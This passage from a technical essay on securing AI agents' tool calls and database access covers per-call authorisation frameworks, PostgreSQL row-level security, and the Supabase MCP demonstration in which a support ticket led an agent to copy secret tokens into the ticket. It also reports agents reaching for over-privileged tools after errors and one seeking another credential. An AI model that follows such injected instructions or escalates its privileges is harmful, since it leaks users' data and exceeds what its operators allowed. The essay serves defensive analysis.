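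Delays this short hardly matter compared with the time a language model takes to choose its next step. But the experiments involved no language model and no attacker, so the case for the framework's security depends on its proofs. These assume that every access goes through the check and that the system knows who the user is. The second assumption was false at ServiceNow, where a stranger linked to an administrator's account could have delegated to an agent in the administrator's name. That delegation would still have met all the conditions of the proof.

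## Permitted tools, unchecked values: an audit of three agent frameworks

Even when the shop has correctly identified Ana and given its support agent the right role, it still has to decide whether to allow each refund, because the model fills in the order, the amount and the account that gets the money, and a malicious support ticket may have influenced all three.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether agent frameworks check these values before they run a tool. Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher, read the public source code of LangChain (with its sister library LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Agent Toolkit from the payment company Stripe. None of them makes this check by default.

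### Offering a refund tool and authorising a refund

A developer offers an agent a refund tool by adding the tool's name, description and argument types to the list in the prompt. This list limits which tools the model can call. The framework can also check the argument types, so it would reject a refund of "sixty" where the tool expects a number. But the attacker's account in the paper's example, `acct_ATTACKER_999`, has a valid format, so it would pass a type check even if refunds to it aren't allowed.

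That requires per-call authorisation, which checks each tool call's actual values outside the model before the call runs. Mellafe Zuvic calls merely offering tools "capability gating", although these capabilities, unlike Hardy's, don't identify a particular object. If a framework checks only the tool's name and argument types, the model in effect authorises its own requests, and the agent becomes a confused deputy.

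The three frameworks leave this gap in slightly different ways:

- LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check the argument types and then run it. Developers can attach callbacks, which are functions that run at set points along the way, but a callback's return value does not reliably block the call.
- LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes the model's values to it. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, the model gets an error message, but nobody gets a security alert.
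- Stripe's toolkit lets the developer choose which kinds of action to offer and use a key with limited permissions. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and payment that the model chose.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with real LangChain tools connected to a mock payment system. The test replaced the model's output with fixed text containing a call to change the merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain ran the tool, and the account changed. A similar test of LlamaIndex had the same result. Because the text was fixed, these tests do not measure how often a model would make such a call.

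Mellafe Zuvic does not present the gap as a vulnerability, since the frameworks leave the check to the developer by design. That is partly reasonable, because a general-purpose library has no built-in record of which orders belong to Ana. The library could still block a payment tool from running until the developer supplies a rule, which would make forgetting the rule much less dangerous.

### Optional checks in LangChain and Stripe

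LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes an add-on that pauses chosen tools until a person approves, edits or rejects the call. In recent versions, the developer can supply a function that checks the call's values, so the shop could require approval only for refunds above 50 euros. The function can send a call for review or let it run, but cannot reject it. Any tool the developer hasn't listed runs without review.

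The function also runs again after the reviewer has answered, which can let a rejected action through. Suppose the shop reviews only refunds requested outside office hours. The agent requests one at 8:55 and the reviewer rejects it at 9:05. If the function uses the current time, its second run returns that no review is needed, and the refund goes through despite the rejection.

Stripe's restricted keys are coarser. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, the owner sets each type of resource to none, read or write, which limits neither the amount of a refund nor whose payment it reverses. Stripe's hosted MCP server, which the audit did not cover, also requires a person to confirm refunds when an agent uses that person's login, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. The same tool handles refunds and many other changes, so the confirmation depends on the requested action and not just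 on the tool's name. For agents with their own keys, *Set up two-party approvals* lists default rules that cover new refunds and payouts, although the account's owner can delete them.

These improve on an unchecked call, but a shop with hundreds of refunds a day would have to pay somebody to approve them. If the values were checked automatically, people would only have to review the doubtful cases.

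### ScopeGate, stage by stage

Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, is an enforcement point between the model and the tools. It checks each call against the operator's policy without using a language model. For Ana's conversation, the shop's policy might list the refund tool, her orders 987 and 1041, and a ceiling of 100 euros. It might also require an idempotency key, a unique label for one operation. A payment service that receives the same key twice carries out the operation only once.

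The table follows two calls through the stages:

| Stage | What ScopeGate checks | 60 euros on order 1041 | 60 euros on order 1042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy lists the tool | Pass | Pass |
| Authorisation | Every restricted value is on its list | Pass | Fail, since 1042 is not Ana's order |
| Money | The amount is a number from 0 to the ceiling | Pass | Not reached |
| Repeats | The surrounding program has supplied an idempotency key | Pass | Not reached |
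| Default | Refuse unless every stage has passed | The refund runs | The refund never runs |

An error inside ScopeGate also counts as a refusal. Mellafe Zuvic learned how much such details matter when an early version accepted an amount of NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers use for undefined results. Any comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that refuses amounts above the ceiling lets it through:

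unsafe: refuse if amount > ceiling

safe: allow only if amount is finite and 0 ≤ amount ≤ ceiling

The policy must not contain anything that came from a model, even indirectly, and it must stay fixed for the whole conversation. The shop's software could load the list of Ana's orders from the order system when she logs in. If the agent could add orders to the list, the stranger's ticket could get it to add order 1042 and then refund it. The drawback is that an order Ana places during the chat would not be on the list.

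ScopeGate cannot stop a harmful choice among permitted values. If the ticket leads the agent to refund 100 euros on order 987, which arrived intact, the refund passes every stage. The published algorithm checks each value separately, so it cannot compare the refund with the price of the order. It also keeps no running total, so an agent could pay out 100 euros several times as long as each refund had its own key. The order system would have to enforce these limits, or the shop would have to extend ScopeGate.

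### Three zeros

Mellafe Zuvic reports three tests of ScopeGate:

- It let through 0 of 48 prepared bypasses. These included account names with invisible characters or lookalike letters, misspelled tool names, odd amounts and missing idempotency keys.
- In an adaptive run, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and saw the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate blocked them all. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed.
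- It wrongly refused 0 of 10 legitimate calls.

The samples are small, and Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the control and the 48 bypasses, so the bypasses cover only the tricks he thought of. The ten legitimate calls are too few to show that ScopeGate rarely blocks legitimate use. If it wrongly refused a quarter of all legitimate calls, it would still allow all ten about 6% of the time (0.75^10). Mellafe Zuvic says the zeros apply only to these tests.

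A larger sample would not help much with the unauthorised attempts, though. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested a similar external check with 316 to 450 trials per condition. After reading a forged record, GPT-5.1 attempted the forbidden call every time, and the check rejected every attempt. The paper describes the resulting 0% as true "by construction", because the check always refuses a call without a valid token. Likewise, if 1042 is not on Ana's list, ScopeGate will refuse it however often the agent asks. It is less certain whether a real company would fill the lists correctly and send every call through the gate, and Mellafe Zuvic's tests do not address this.

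### How often models attempt an unauthorised call

The missing check matters more if models often make bad tool calls. Mellafe Zuvic cites his companion benchmark, which tested 27 models with injected instructions that presented a harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60.3% of the time, and the 15 flagship models 18.9%. These figures measure attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts.

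The paper names only five of the 27 models:

| Model | Group | Attempt rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Cheaper | 1.000 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Cheaper | 1.000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Cheaper | 0.980 |
| GLM-5.2 | Flagship | 0.087 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | Flagship | 0.000 |

GPT-4o mini was released in July 2024 and GLM-4.5-Air in July 2025, so both were already old when the paper appeared in June 2026. The sweep includes nothing released since then. Its results support the claim that cheap models, which companies may prefer for high-volume work, were much easier to hijack than flagships, but they are a poor guide to the hijack rate for a cheap model that a company would choose today. The paper gives no confidence interval for the two averages and reports that both groups had outliers with high rates.

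The attacker's wording makes a large difference. In a separate experiment, GLM-4.7 attempted the harmful action in 28.3% of cases when the injected instruction was crude, and in every case when it looked like part of the task. *INFUSE* describes the same weakness in GPT-5, which often carried out injected instructions as if the task required them. GPT-5 still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. A customer like Ana would therefore get her refund and have no reason to suspect the agent had also done something else.

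### AgentCap checks where a value came from

ScopeGate needs a list of permitted values, and somebody has to work out what belongs on it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, check the origin of a value instead. Their system, AgentCap, handles a call like this:

1. Before the agent runs, a developer writes a policy. For each tool, it states the permitted purposes, the tools that the agent must have used first and the arguments that are sensitive.
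2. The agent proposes a call and declares its purpose.
3. AgentCap looks up where each sensitive value has appeared. It accepts a value from the user's request or from a field that the policy marks as trusted, and rejects one that appears only in untrusted text.
4. If the other conditions also hold, AgentCap issues a signed token for the call. In the paper's banking example, the token is valid for 30 seconds and one use.
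5. A separate program checks the token and then runs the tool.

The declared purpose is weak protection, because the model chooses it and a hijacked model can declare a permitted one. The third step gives more protection. Ana's message mentions order 1041, so a refund on that order can go ahead. If order 1042 appears only in a stranger's ticket, AgentCap rejects the refund, even though the tool is permitted and the number is in the right format.

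But Ana could type 1042 herself. AgentCap would then accept the number because it came from the user's request. Trusting the request is reasonable for an assistant whose owner may use everything it can reach, but a shop serving outside customers would also need to check who owns the order, which ScopeGate's list would do.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public collections of attacks, AgentDojo with 949 attacked tasks and InjecAgent with 1,054. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

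| Test | Model | Without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0.0% |

The goal of some of the remaining attacks was only to make the agent write a certain reply, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others used an argument that the policy had not marked as sensitive, or a value from a field with no label. AgentCap also blocked some legitimate work. Without an attack, GPT-5.4 completed 7.2 percentage points fewer AgentDojo tasks with AgentCap than without it, and GPT-4o completed 3.1 points fewer. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentCap let through about as many attacks as Progent, an earlier system in which a model generated the policies, and the agent completed more tasks with AgentCap.

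This is better evidence than Mellafe Zuvic's because it comes from far more attacks, and other researchers wrote them. But Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their AgentDojo policies from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's own user tasks. A shop cannot read its customers' requests in advance, so its policies would probably block more legitimate calls or leave more gaps. Each test also ran only once, and the attackers did not adapt to AgentCap.

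Writing a consistent policy is difficult even for specialists. AgentCap includes a program that looks for conflicting rules. In an example customer-service policy, the program found two rules that together made it impossible to delete any customer.

AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent. The score starts at 0.8, and every refused call reduces it by 30%:

0.8 → 0.56 → 0.392 → 0.274

After the second refusal the agent can no longer change anything, and after the third it loses all access. This quickly contains a hijacked agent. But if one score covers the agent's work for all customers, a stranger could shut down the shop's support by planting a few malicious tickets.

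### AC4A works out what a call would touch

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, start from the records that a call would affect. Each application supplies a permission function, which takes the name of the operation and its actual values and returns the permissions the call needs. If an agent asks for the calendar events from 1 to 31 January 2024, the function returns permission to read January 2024. AC4A then subtracts what the user has granted:

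remaining = needed − granted

The call runs only if nothing remains. In a demonstration, a user allowed the agent to read June 2026 in a calendar. AC4A blocked the agent from reading July, and also from adding an event on 29 June, because reading and creating are separate permissions. It also blocked the agent from booking flight DL 1847 until the user granted permission for that flight.

At the shop, the function could translate a refund call into "refund, customer 17, order 1041". Permission for Ana's orders would allow this refund but not one for her neighbour's order 1042, even if Ana had typed that number herself. But AC4A does not track where a number came from, so a ticket could still lead the agent to refund the wrong one of Ana's own orders. AgentCap might catch that mistake if the order number appeared only in the ticket. The shop could use both checks, since they cover different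 mistakes.

AC4A has no good way to express the shop's 100-euro limit. Sharma and Grossman give the example of a checkout below 200 dollars, which a developer would have to define as a separate resource. Permissions also last until somebody removes them, so an agent that is allowed to change one event on a given day can later delete another event on that day. AC4A depends on the permission function being correct but cannot verify it. If the function returns only January for a call that also reads half of February, the agent can see events that the user never agreed to share.

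AC4A also works for browser agents, by covering parts of a web page before the agent sees it. Sharma and Grossman wrote rules for Outlook's calendar without Microsoft's help. With similar rules for the shop's website, Ana could let a browser agent see her orders but not her saved card. But elements without a rule stay visible, so a redesign of the page could expose the card again. The evidence so far consists of demonstrations, without measurements of how often AC4A stops attacks or refuses legitimate calls.

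Both systems need a developer to describe every tool or operation in advance. *ToolFence* (2026) gives part of this work to a language model, which writes a plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. The model is given only the user's task and the tool descriptions. Its plan can require each sensitive value to come from a particular field of a particular tool's result. A malicious ticket cannot influence this plan, but the model may still misinterpret the user's request. Mellafe Zuvic's rule against any model output in the policy would forbid this approach.

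### Stronger tools than the task needs

An agent can use more authority than necessary even when nobody attacks it and every value is correct. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 scenarios that each gave the agent three ordinary tools and three with broader powers. Any of the six could complete the task alone. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which checks and logs the change, or write directly to the employee database and skip those checks.

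To test how agents respond to failures, the researchers made the ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. They counted the scenarios in which an agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 more after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 more after two had failed. The agent at PocketOS behaved similarly when it looked for another credential after the first failed to match.

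Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably stop it from using overly powerful tools. Yang and colleagues found that such training cut one Qwen model's harmful behaviour on a separate test from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of overly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at this problem worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's use of such tools to 27.0%.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and found that the original measure misses many unnecessary uses of powerful tools. Every ordinary tool works on the second try, so an agent never needs a powerful one, but the measure doesn't count cases where an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one. Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on the original measure but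 used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one in 7.9% of scenarios, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks because it usually reported the errors and stopped instead of trying again.

Parkinson and colleagues then added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". On most models, this mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. The labels worked better when combined with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and retry it after an error. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%, but it still used one in 39.3% of scenarios.

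None of the models in these two studies is newer than the first half of 2026, and later ones may choose tools better. The scenarios are simulations in which a powerful tool is never necessary, whereas in real work it sometimes is. Even so, per-call checks are a poor way to stop agents from using needlessly powerful tools. If the shop's policy lists a tool that writes directly to the orders table, a call to it with order 1041 and 60 euros would pass every stage of ScopeGate. The simplest protection is not to offer the support agent that tool.

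## Row-level security and the Supabase demonstration

A tool that writes directly to the orders table bypasses the order system's checks, but it still has to log in to the database. The database can therefore apply Ana's limits itself, whichever program sends the query and whatever the model has read. Many web applications use PostgreSQL, a free database system that takes queries in a language called SQL. It offers several ways to apply such limits.

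### Roles, grants and views

A program connects to PostgreSQL under a role, which can stand for one account or a group of accounts. A new role cannot read or change other roles' tables until someone grants it that right. The main rights are SELECT for reading rows, and INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE for adding, changing and removing them.

A grant can cover a whole table or only some of its columns. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a chapter of the official manual, shows this with a table of user accounts. Ordinary users may read every column except the password hashes. Alice, an ordinary user, gets the error "permission denied" when she requests the whole table, but she can retrieve the permitted columns for every user if she names only those.

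Grants alone would block much of the access that the shop's support agent does not need. The agent does not need to read the salary table or the table of API keys the shop uses with its suppliers. If its role has no grant on those tables, it cannot read them, however persuasive the text in a ticket is.

A view is a stored query that other queries can treat as a table. The shop could create a view of undelivered orders and grant the agent access to the view but not to the orders table. This works because PostgreSQL normally checks access to the underlying table against the rights of the view's owner, as PostgreSQL's *CREATE POLICY* explains. It also applies the row rules that apply to the owner, so an administrator who is exempt from those rules can create a view that exempts everyone who reads it. Version 15 added the `security_invoker` option, which makes a view use the reader's rights instead.

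If the shop used views to separate Ana's orders from her neighbour's, it would need one for every customer. Row-level security does this with one rule for the whole table.

### A policy for the orders table

Suppose the orders table contains these rows:

| id | customer_id | price | address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 987 | 17 | 120 | 4 Mill Lane |
| 1041 | 17 | 60 | 4 Mill Lane |
| 1042 | 18 | 85 | 6 Mill Lane |

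The shop could set up the agent's access like this:

```
GRANT SELECT (id, customer_id, price, address),
      UPDATE (address)
  ON orders TO support_agent;

ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders TO support_agent
  USING (customer_id =
    nullif(current_setting('app.customer_id', true), '')::int);
```

The grant lets the agent read four columns and change one. The second command turns on row-level security, so PostgreSQL hides every row from the agent unless a policy allows it. The policy allows a row if its customer number equals `app.customer_id`, which the shop's software sets for each request. If the software has not set it, the comparison gives null, which PostgreSQL treats as a refusal, and the agent sees no orders.

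A USING condition applies to rows already in the table, while a WITH CHECK condition applies to the new contents of a row that a command would add or change. If a policy has only a USING condition, as here, PostgreSQL applies it to both. Even if the agent had a grant on the customer number, it could not transfer order 1041 to customer 18, because the changed row would fail the condition.

WITH CHECK can also hold the shop's refund limit, which did not fit into an OAuth scope. Suppose the shop pays out whatever appears in a refunds table:

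```
GRANT INSERT (order_id, amount) ON refunds TO support_agent;

ALTER TABLE refunds ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY small_refunds ON refunds
  FOR INSERT TO support_agent
  WITH CHECK (
    amount > 0 AND amount <= 100
    AND EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM orders
                WHERE orders.id = refunds.order_id
                  AND refunds.amount <= orders.price));
```

The condition on the orders table runs with the agent's own rights, so it finds only Ana's orders. A refund of 60 euros on order 1041 passes, but one of 61 euros fails, as does a refund of 60 euros on order 1042. Like ScopeGate, the policy keeps no running total, so the shop would need another rule against refunding the same order twice.

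### From Ana's login to her rows

The order system already receives a signed token that names Ana as customer 17. When the agent asks for her orders, the request goes through these steps:

1. The order system checks the token's signature, audience and expiry time, and takes the number 17 from its subject.
2. It opens a transaction, a group of commands that PostgreSQL treats as a unit, under the role `support_agent`.
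3. It runs `set_config('app.customer_id', '17', true)`. The last argument limits the setting to this transaction.
4. It runs the query `SELECT id, price FROM orders`.
5. PostgreSQL checks the column grant and adds the policy's condition to the query. It returns orders 987 and 1041.
6. The order system ends the transaction, and the customer number disappears with it.

Now suppose a ticket leads the agent to look up order 1042. The query that PostgreSQL carries out is in effect:

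```
SELECT id, price FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 17 AND id = 1042;
```

No row meets both conditions, so the query returns an empty result without an error, and the agent cannot tell whether the order belongs to somebody else or does not exist. If the agent tries to change the address on order 1042, PostgreSQL again raises no error and reports that it updated 0 rows. Trying to refund the order does produce an error, because a failed WITH CHECK condition aborts the whole command.

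An empty result keeps the agent from confirming that order 1042 exists. But it also doesn't alert anyone to an attack, and the agent may tell a customer that an order is missing when a faulty policy is hiding it. To detect such attacks, the shop has to log the attempts in the order system.

This arrangement is safe only if the order system writes the SQL and the model just fills in values. Any role can change a setting like `app.customer_id`, so an agent with a tool that runs arbitrary SQL could set it to 18 and read the neighbour's orders. For such an agent, the identity has to come from the login. The manual's basic example does this by comparing each row with `current_user`, the name of the current database role. That works for a company's own staff, but a shop would have to create a database login for every customer.

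### Shared connections

Opening a database connection takes time, so most web software keeps a pool of open connections and lends them to one request after another. If a request leaves its user's identity set on a connection, the next customer's request can run under that identity.

If a developer writes `false` instead of `true` in the third step, the number 17 stays on the connection after Ana's request. If her neighbour's request then gets the same connection and a bug skips the step that should set the number to 18, PostgreSQL returns Ana's orders to her neighbour. The policy is correct but is applied with the wrong customer number, much as ServiceNow's role check used the wrong account.

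With `true`, the same bug would give the neighbour an empty list, which is an annoyance but not a leak. A test that runs two customers' requests one after the other on a single connection would catch the mistake.

### Roles that skip the rules

PostgreSQL doesn't apply row policies to superusers or roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute. It also doesn't apply them to a table's owner, unless the owner has set FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY on the table. These exemptions are useful for backups, which could otherwise silently omit rows that somebody would later need to restore.

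The owner's exemption is easy to overlook because web software often creates its own tables and queries them under the same role. Any policy the developer adds then has no effect. FORCE applies policies to the owner, but not to superusers or roles with BYPASSRLS. Bytebase's *Postgres Row Level Security (RLS)*, a guide for developers, wrongly presents FORCE as a remedy for the superuser exemption. If a team followed that advice and connected its agent as a superuser, the agent would bypass every row policy.

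### The ticket that asked for secrets

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases for developers and gives each one a web interface that an app can call directly from the user's browser. *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) reports that AI agents now create 60% of new Supabase databases. In 2025 General Analysis, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, demonstrated an attack on a developer who connects an agent to their database through Supabase's MCP server.

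The database in the demonstration belongs to a customer-support system. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes three parties with very different access:

| Party | Database role | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | `anon` | Can create a ticket and add messages to it |
| Support worker | A limited support role | Can read and answer tickets, but not open sensitive tables |
| Developer's agent, in the Cursor editor | `service_role` | Can run any SQL on any table, without row rules |

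Willison, in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, summarises the attack:

1. The attacker files a support ticket. Part of its text is addressed to the agent and instructs it to read the table `integration_tokens` and add the contents to the ticket as a new message.
2. The developer asks the agent to list the latest support tickets.
3. The agent reads the ticket and follows the instructions. It queries the table of secret tokens, which PostgreSQL allows because `service_role` skips the row rules.
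4. It inserts the tokens into the table of support messages.
5. The attacker opens the ticket and reads them.

The attacker needed no more access than any customer has, and nobody stole a credential or broke a database rule. Pomerium calls the agent a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example.

If the agent had connected under the support worker's role, ordinary table permissions would have stopped it from reading the tokens, even without row-level security. Row-level security would matter for a different attack, in which the attacker uses the ticket to request other customers' messages. The support role can read those messages because support workers have to answer them. To stop that attack, the shop would have to limit the agent to one customer's tickets at a time.

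Such attacks are possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Most earlier examples needed several MCP servers to supply all three, but in the Supabase demonstration a single server did.

### Supabase's reply

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (16 September 2025) disputes the headline that its MCP server can leak an entire database. Supabase says that no customer has reported a leak through MCP and that MCP does not bypass row-level security. It says the rules "remain fully enforced", although a server may run with higher privilege, as it did in this case.

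Supabase is right that the flaw is not specific to its product or to MCP. Any agent that reads strangers' text over a connection with full access is vulnerable in the same way. The row-level security rules stayed in force for the customer and the support worker but did not apply to the agent's connection. The claim that the rules remain fully enforced is accurate about PostgreSQL, but it would mislead a developer who relied on them to contain the agent.

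As with ServiceNow, the absence of reported leaks is weak evidence that none occurred, because a leak would appear in the logs only as a query from the developer's own agent.

General Analysis was right that the attack needed nothing unusual. Supabase describes the setup as a default MCP server used through Cursor, and concedes that many of its users build directly on their live databases. That weakens its main advice, which is never to connect an agent to production data. The advice is sound, but a solo developer with only one database can't follow it without first creating a second. Supabase also admits that its earlier defences reduced the risk without removing it. It had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model to ignore any commands in the results, and had experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content.

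A read-only mode already existed and would have stopped step 4, because the agent could not have written the tokens into the ticket. But the agent could still have read them, and a coding agent that can also fetch web pages could send them out that way. Both Willison and Supabase regard prompt injection as a serious danger even in read-only mode.

Supabase promised five improvements: support for running the MCP server in the user's own isolated environment, a production mode that locks down risky behaviour, branching (separate copies of a database for experiments), an MCP server that respects existing row rules, and access tokens with finer scopes. By July 2026 it had made partial progress. Supabase's guide to the server lists tools for creating, merging and deleting branches. Supabase also now hosts a version of the server itself, which it did not do when it wrote the reply. Developers can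 switch off whole groups of tools or use read-only mode, which runs queries under a read-only database user. Supabase recommends read-only mode but does not require it, and developers have to request it in the server's address. It is unclear whether the production mode and the finer scopes have shipped. They would help more than read-only mode, because a token limited to certain data could have kept the agent from reaching the secrets at all.

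### How common such connections are

The setup instructions for other database MCP servers also tend to request too much access. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of 254 public servers. It sorted database operations into three classes (reading, changing data, and administration) and compared the access each server's instructions requested with what its code does. In 207 cases (81.5%), the instructions requested a higher class than the code appeared to need. The instructions for 47 servers requested superuser access or all privileges, though 31 of those servers contained only commands for reading and adding rows. One server's instructions recommended a superuser account for reading three metadata tables. The code in 46 repositories (18.1%) contained passwords or complete connection details.

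The 81.5% may be somewhat high because some servers have a general query tool that runs SQL the model writes at run time, and the comparison could not account for these queries. The figure also describes what the instructions recommend, which is not necessarily what users set up.

Ma and colleagues propose a control for servers whose credentials nobody has narrowed. Their system, MAP, sits in the operating system of the machine that runs the MCP server. The operator gives each server a ceiling, and MAP reads every query on its way to the database:

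allowed = class of the query ≤ ceiling of the server that sent it

In a test, text planted in the context led a reporting server to try to delete a table of users. Its credential allowed this, but MAP blocked the query because the server's ceiling was read-only. Legitimate operations continued to work across the 123 servers that the researchers could get to run. MAP added 28 microseconds to the average query and reduced queries per second by 13.6%.

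MAP classifies a query by its first keyword and lets through messages in formats it does not support. Even a classified query may do more than its class suggests, because a PostgreSQL query that begins with SELECT can call a function that changes data. In the Supabase demonstration, a read-only ceiling, like read-only mode, would have let the agent read the tokens but not post them. MAP also does not distinguish between customers, so it would treat a query for Ana's orders and one for her neighbour's alike.

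### What correct rules still allow

Even if the shop avoids all these mistakes, a malicious ticket can still lead the agent to the wrong order among Ana's own, because the policy has no information about why the agent requests a row. The same could happen with the token and with AC4A.

The database also cannot control what happens to a row after returning it. If the agent has a tool for writing replies, it could put Ana's address into a reply on the attacker's ticket, and preventing that takes a control outside the database. A policy on the tickets table could make the attack harder by showing the agent only messages from Ana's own account, which would keep the attacker's ticket out of the prompt in her conversation.

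Hidden rows can also leak through small differences in timing. PostgreSQL usually applies the policy before the conditions in the user's query. But this can prevent it from using an index, the sorted list that makes searches fast, so it lets certain trusted operations such as "equals" and "less than" run first. It then applies the policy only to the rows that match. If a query matches a hidden row, PostgreSQL spends a little time rejecting it. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, express the total roughly as:

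time for the user's query ≈ time to find the matches + time to apply the policy to them

The result is empty either way, but a slower answer suggests that a hidden match exists. Earlier researchers had used this to test one guess at a time. Espiritu and Cash ask about ranges instead, and halve the range after each answer. A US social security number has nine digits, so about 30 answers are enough to find one:

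log₂(10⁹) ≈ 30

By combining conditions, they can then work out which number belongs with which name, age and postcode, until they have the whole record.

They tested this on an artificial hospital database with a million patients and 10,000 clinics, where each doctor could see only one clinic's patients. Results depended heavily on how the policy was written. One version looked up the doctor's clinic in another table, which takes a measurable amount of time. On a quiet server, a single round of timing gave the right answer in practically every trial. The other version read the clinic from a session setting, as the shop's policy does with the customer number. With that version, one round was right 72.7% of the time and eight rounds 95.6%. With the server's processor at 95% load, even eight rounds were right only 60.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

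The shop's policy is therefore harder to attack, but only because it is quick to evaluate. An attacker must also be able to send many queries of a chosen form and time the answers. An agent whose only tool looks up an order by number gives an attacker little opportunity to do this, while one that writes its own SQL, such as an agent that answers analysts' questions, gives much more.

Uniqueness rules leak information in a simpler way. PostgreSQL has to reject a duplicate value even when row-level security hides the existing row, and the error reveals that the value exists. The PostgreSQL manual suggests using generated numbers as keys, since these mean nothing outside the database.

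### Missing and faulty policies

All of this assumes that someone has written the policies. PostgreSQL leaves row-level security off for new tables, and until someone enables it, any role granted access to a table can read every row. For a long time, Supabase automatically granted its anonymous role access to new tables. Because anyone can call the database's web API from a browser, a developer who forgot to enable row-level security could expose a whole table to the public.

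A policy can also be present and wrong. PostgreSQL combines ordinary policies with OR, so each one can only add rows:

visible = (policy 1 OR policy 2 OR …) AND every restrictive policy

Suppose a developer building a parcel-tracking page adds a policy that lets the agent's role see all shipped orders. The agent can now read every customer's shipped orders, even though Ana's original policy is still in place. If the shop declared the rule about customer numbers as restrictive, it would apply regardless of any policies added later. The shop would then also need at least one ordinary policy to grant access, because restrictive policies only take rows away.

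Several researchers have counted exposed databases, mostly behind apps that people built by describing them to an AI. Lovable, a popular service for this, often uses Supabase to store an app's data. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), which gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, records that insufficient row policies in sites generated by Lovable up to 15 April 2025 let strangers read or write arbitrary tables. Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer is responsible for protecting their own app's data. That position is hard to defend because customers come to Lovable when they can't write the app themselves, let alone its policies. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) quotes a social media post reporting that a researcher had scanned 1,645 Lovable apps and found 170, about one in ten, with databases that anyone could read.

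Later counts are larger:

- In September 2026 the security company UpGuard was able to read 16,326 Supabase databases without any credentials, and over half contained personal data. Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* ("More than 16,000 Supabase databases expose personal data"), reports that UpGuard blames apps designed by AI coding agents. Antipov adds that some of the affected services held messages and payment information.
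- In November, researchers who had analysed 159,041 Lovable apps reported that about 4,000 were leaking private data, including passport scans and more than 200,000 private messages, according to Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*. That is about 2.5%.
- Dobler (2026), in *Tausende Lovable-Apps legen Nutzerdaten ohne Login offen* ("Thousands of Lovable apps expose user data without a login"), gives a count of 7,403 Lovable sites with retrievable email addresses.

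The scans covered different apps and counted different things, so the fall from one in ten to 2.5% does not show that Lovable apps have become safer. UpGuard's figure has no total to compare it with, so it shows the scale of the problem but not the rate. Some tables are meant to be open, such as a shop's product list, so the discovery of personal data matters more than the raw count.

Broader studies suggest that access control is a common weak point in such apps. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) classified 1,186 vulnerabilities. Broken access control was the largest category, with 339, and affected 64% of the apps. Symbiotic Security's *We scanned 1,072 vibe-coded apps* (2026) found at least one critical flaw in 16% of apps that use Supabase, though the company sells tools for finding such flaws. None of these figures covers only row-policy flaws.

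Outside scans like UpGuard's also miss policies that let one logged-in customer read another's orders, because the scans only find tables that are open without a login. To find that mistake, the shop has to log in as Ana and request order 1042.

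## Language models as enforcers of database roles: two benchmarks

Analysts and managers often ask questions for which nobody has prepared a query. Text-to-SQL systems use a language model to turn plain-language questions into SQL. Database grants and row rules can restrict what that SQL does, but some designs instead put the user's role in the prompt and rely on the model to refuse forbidden questions.

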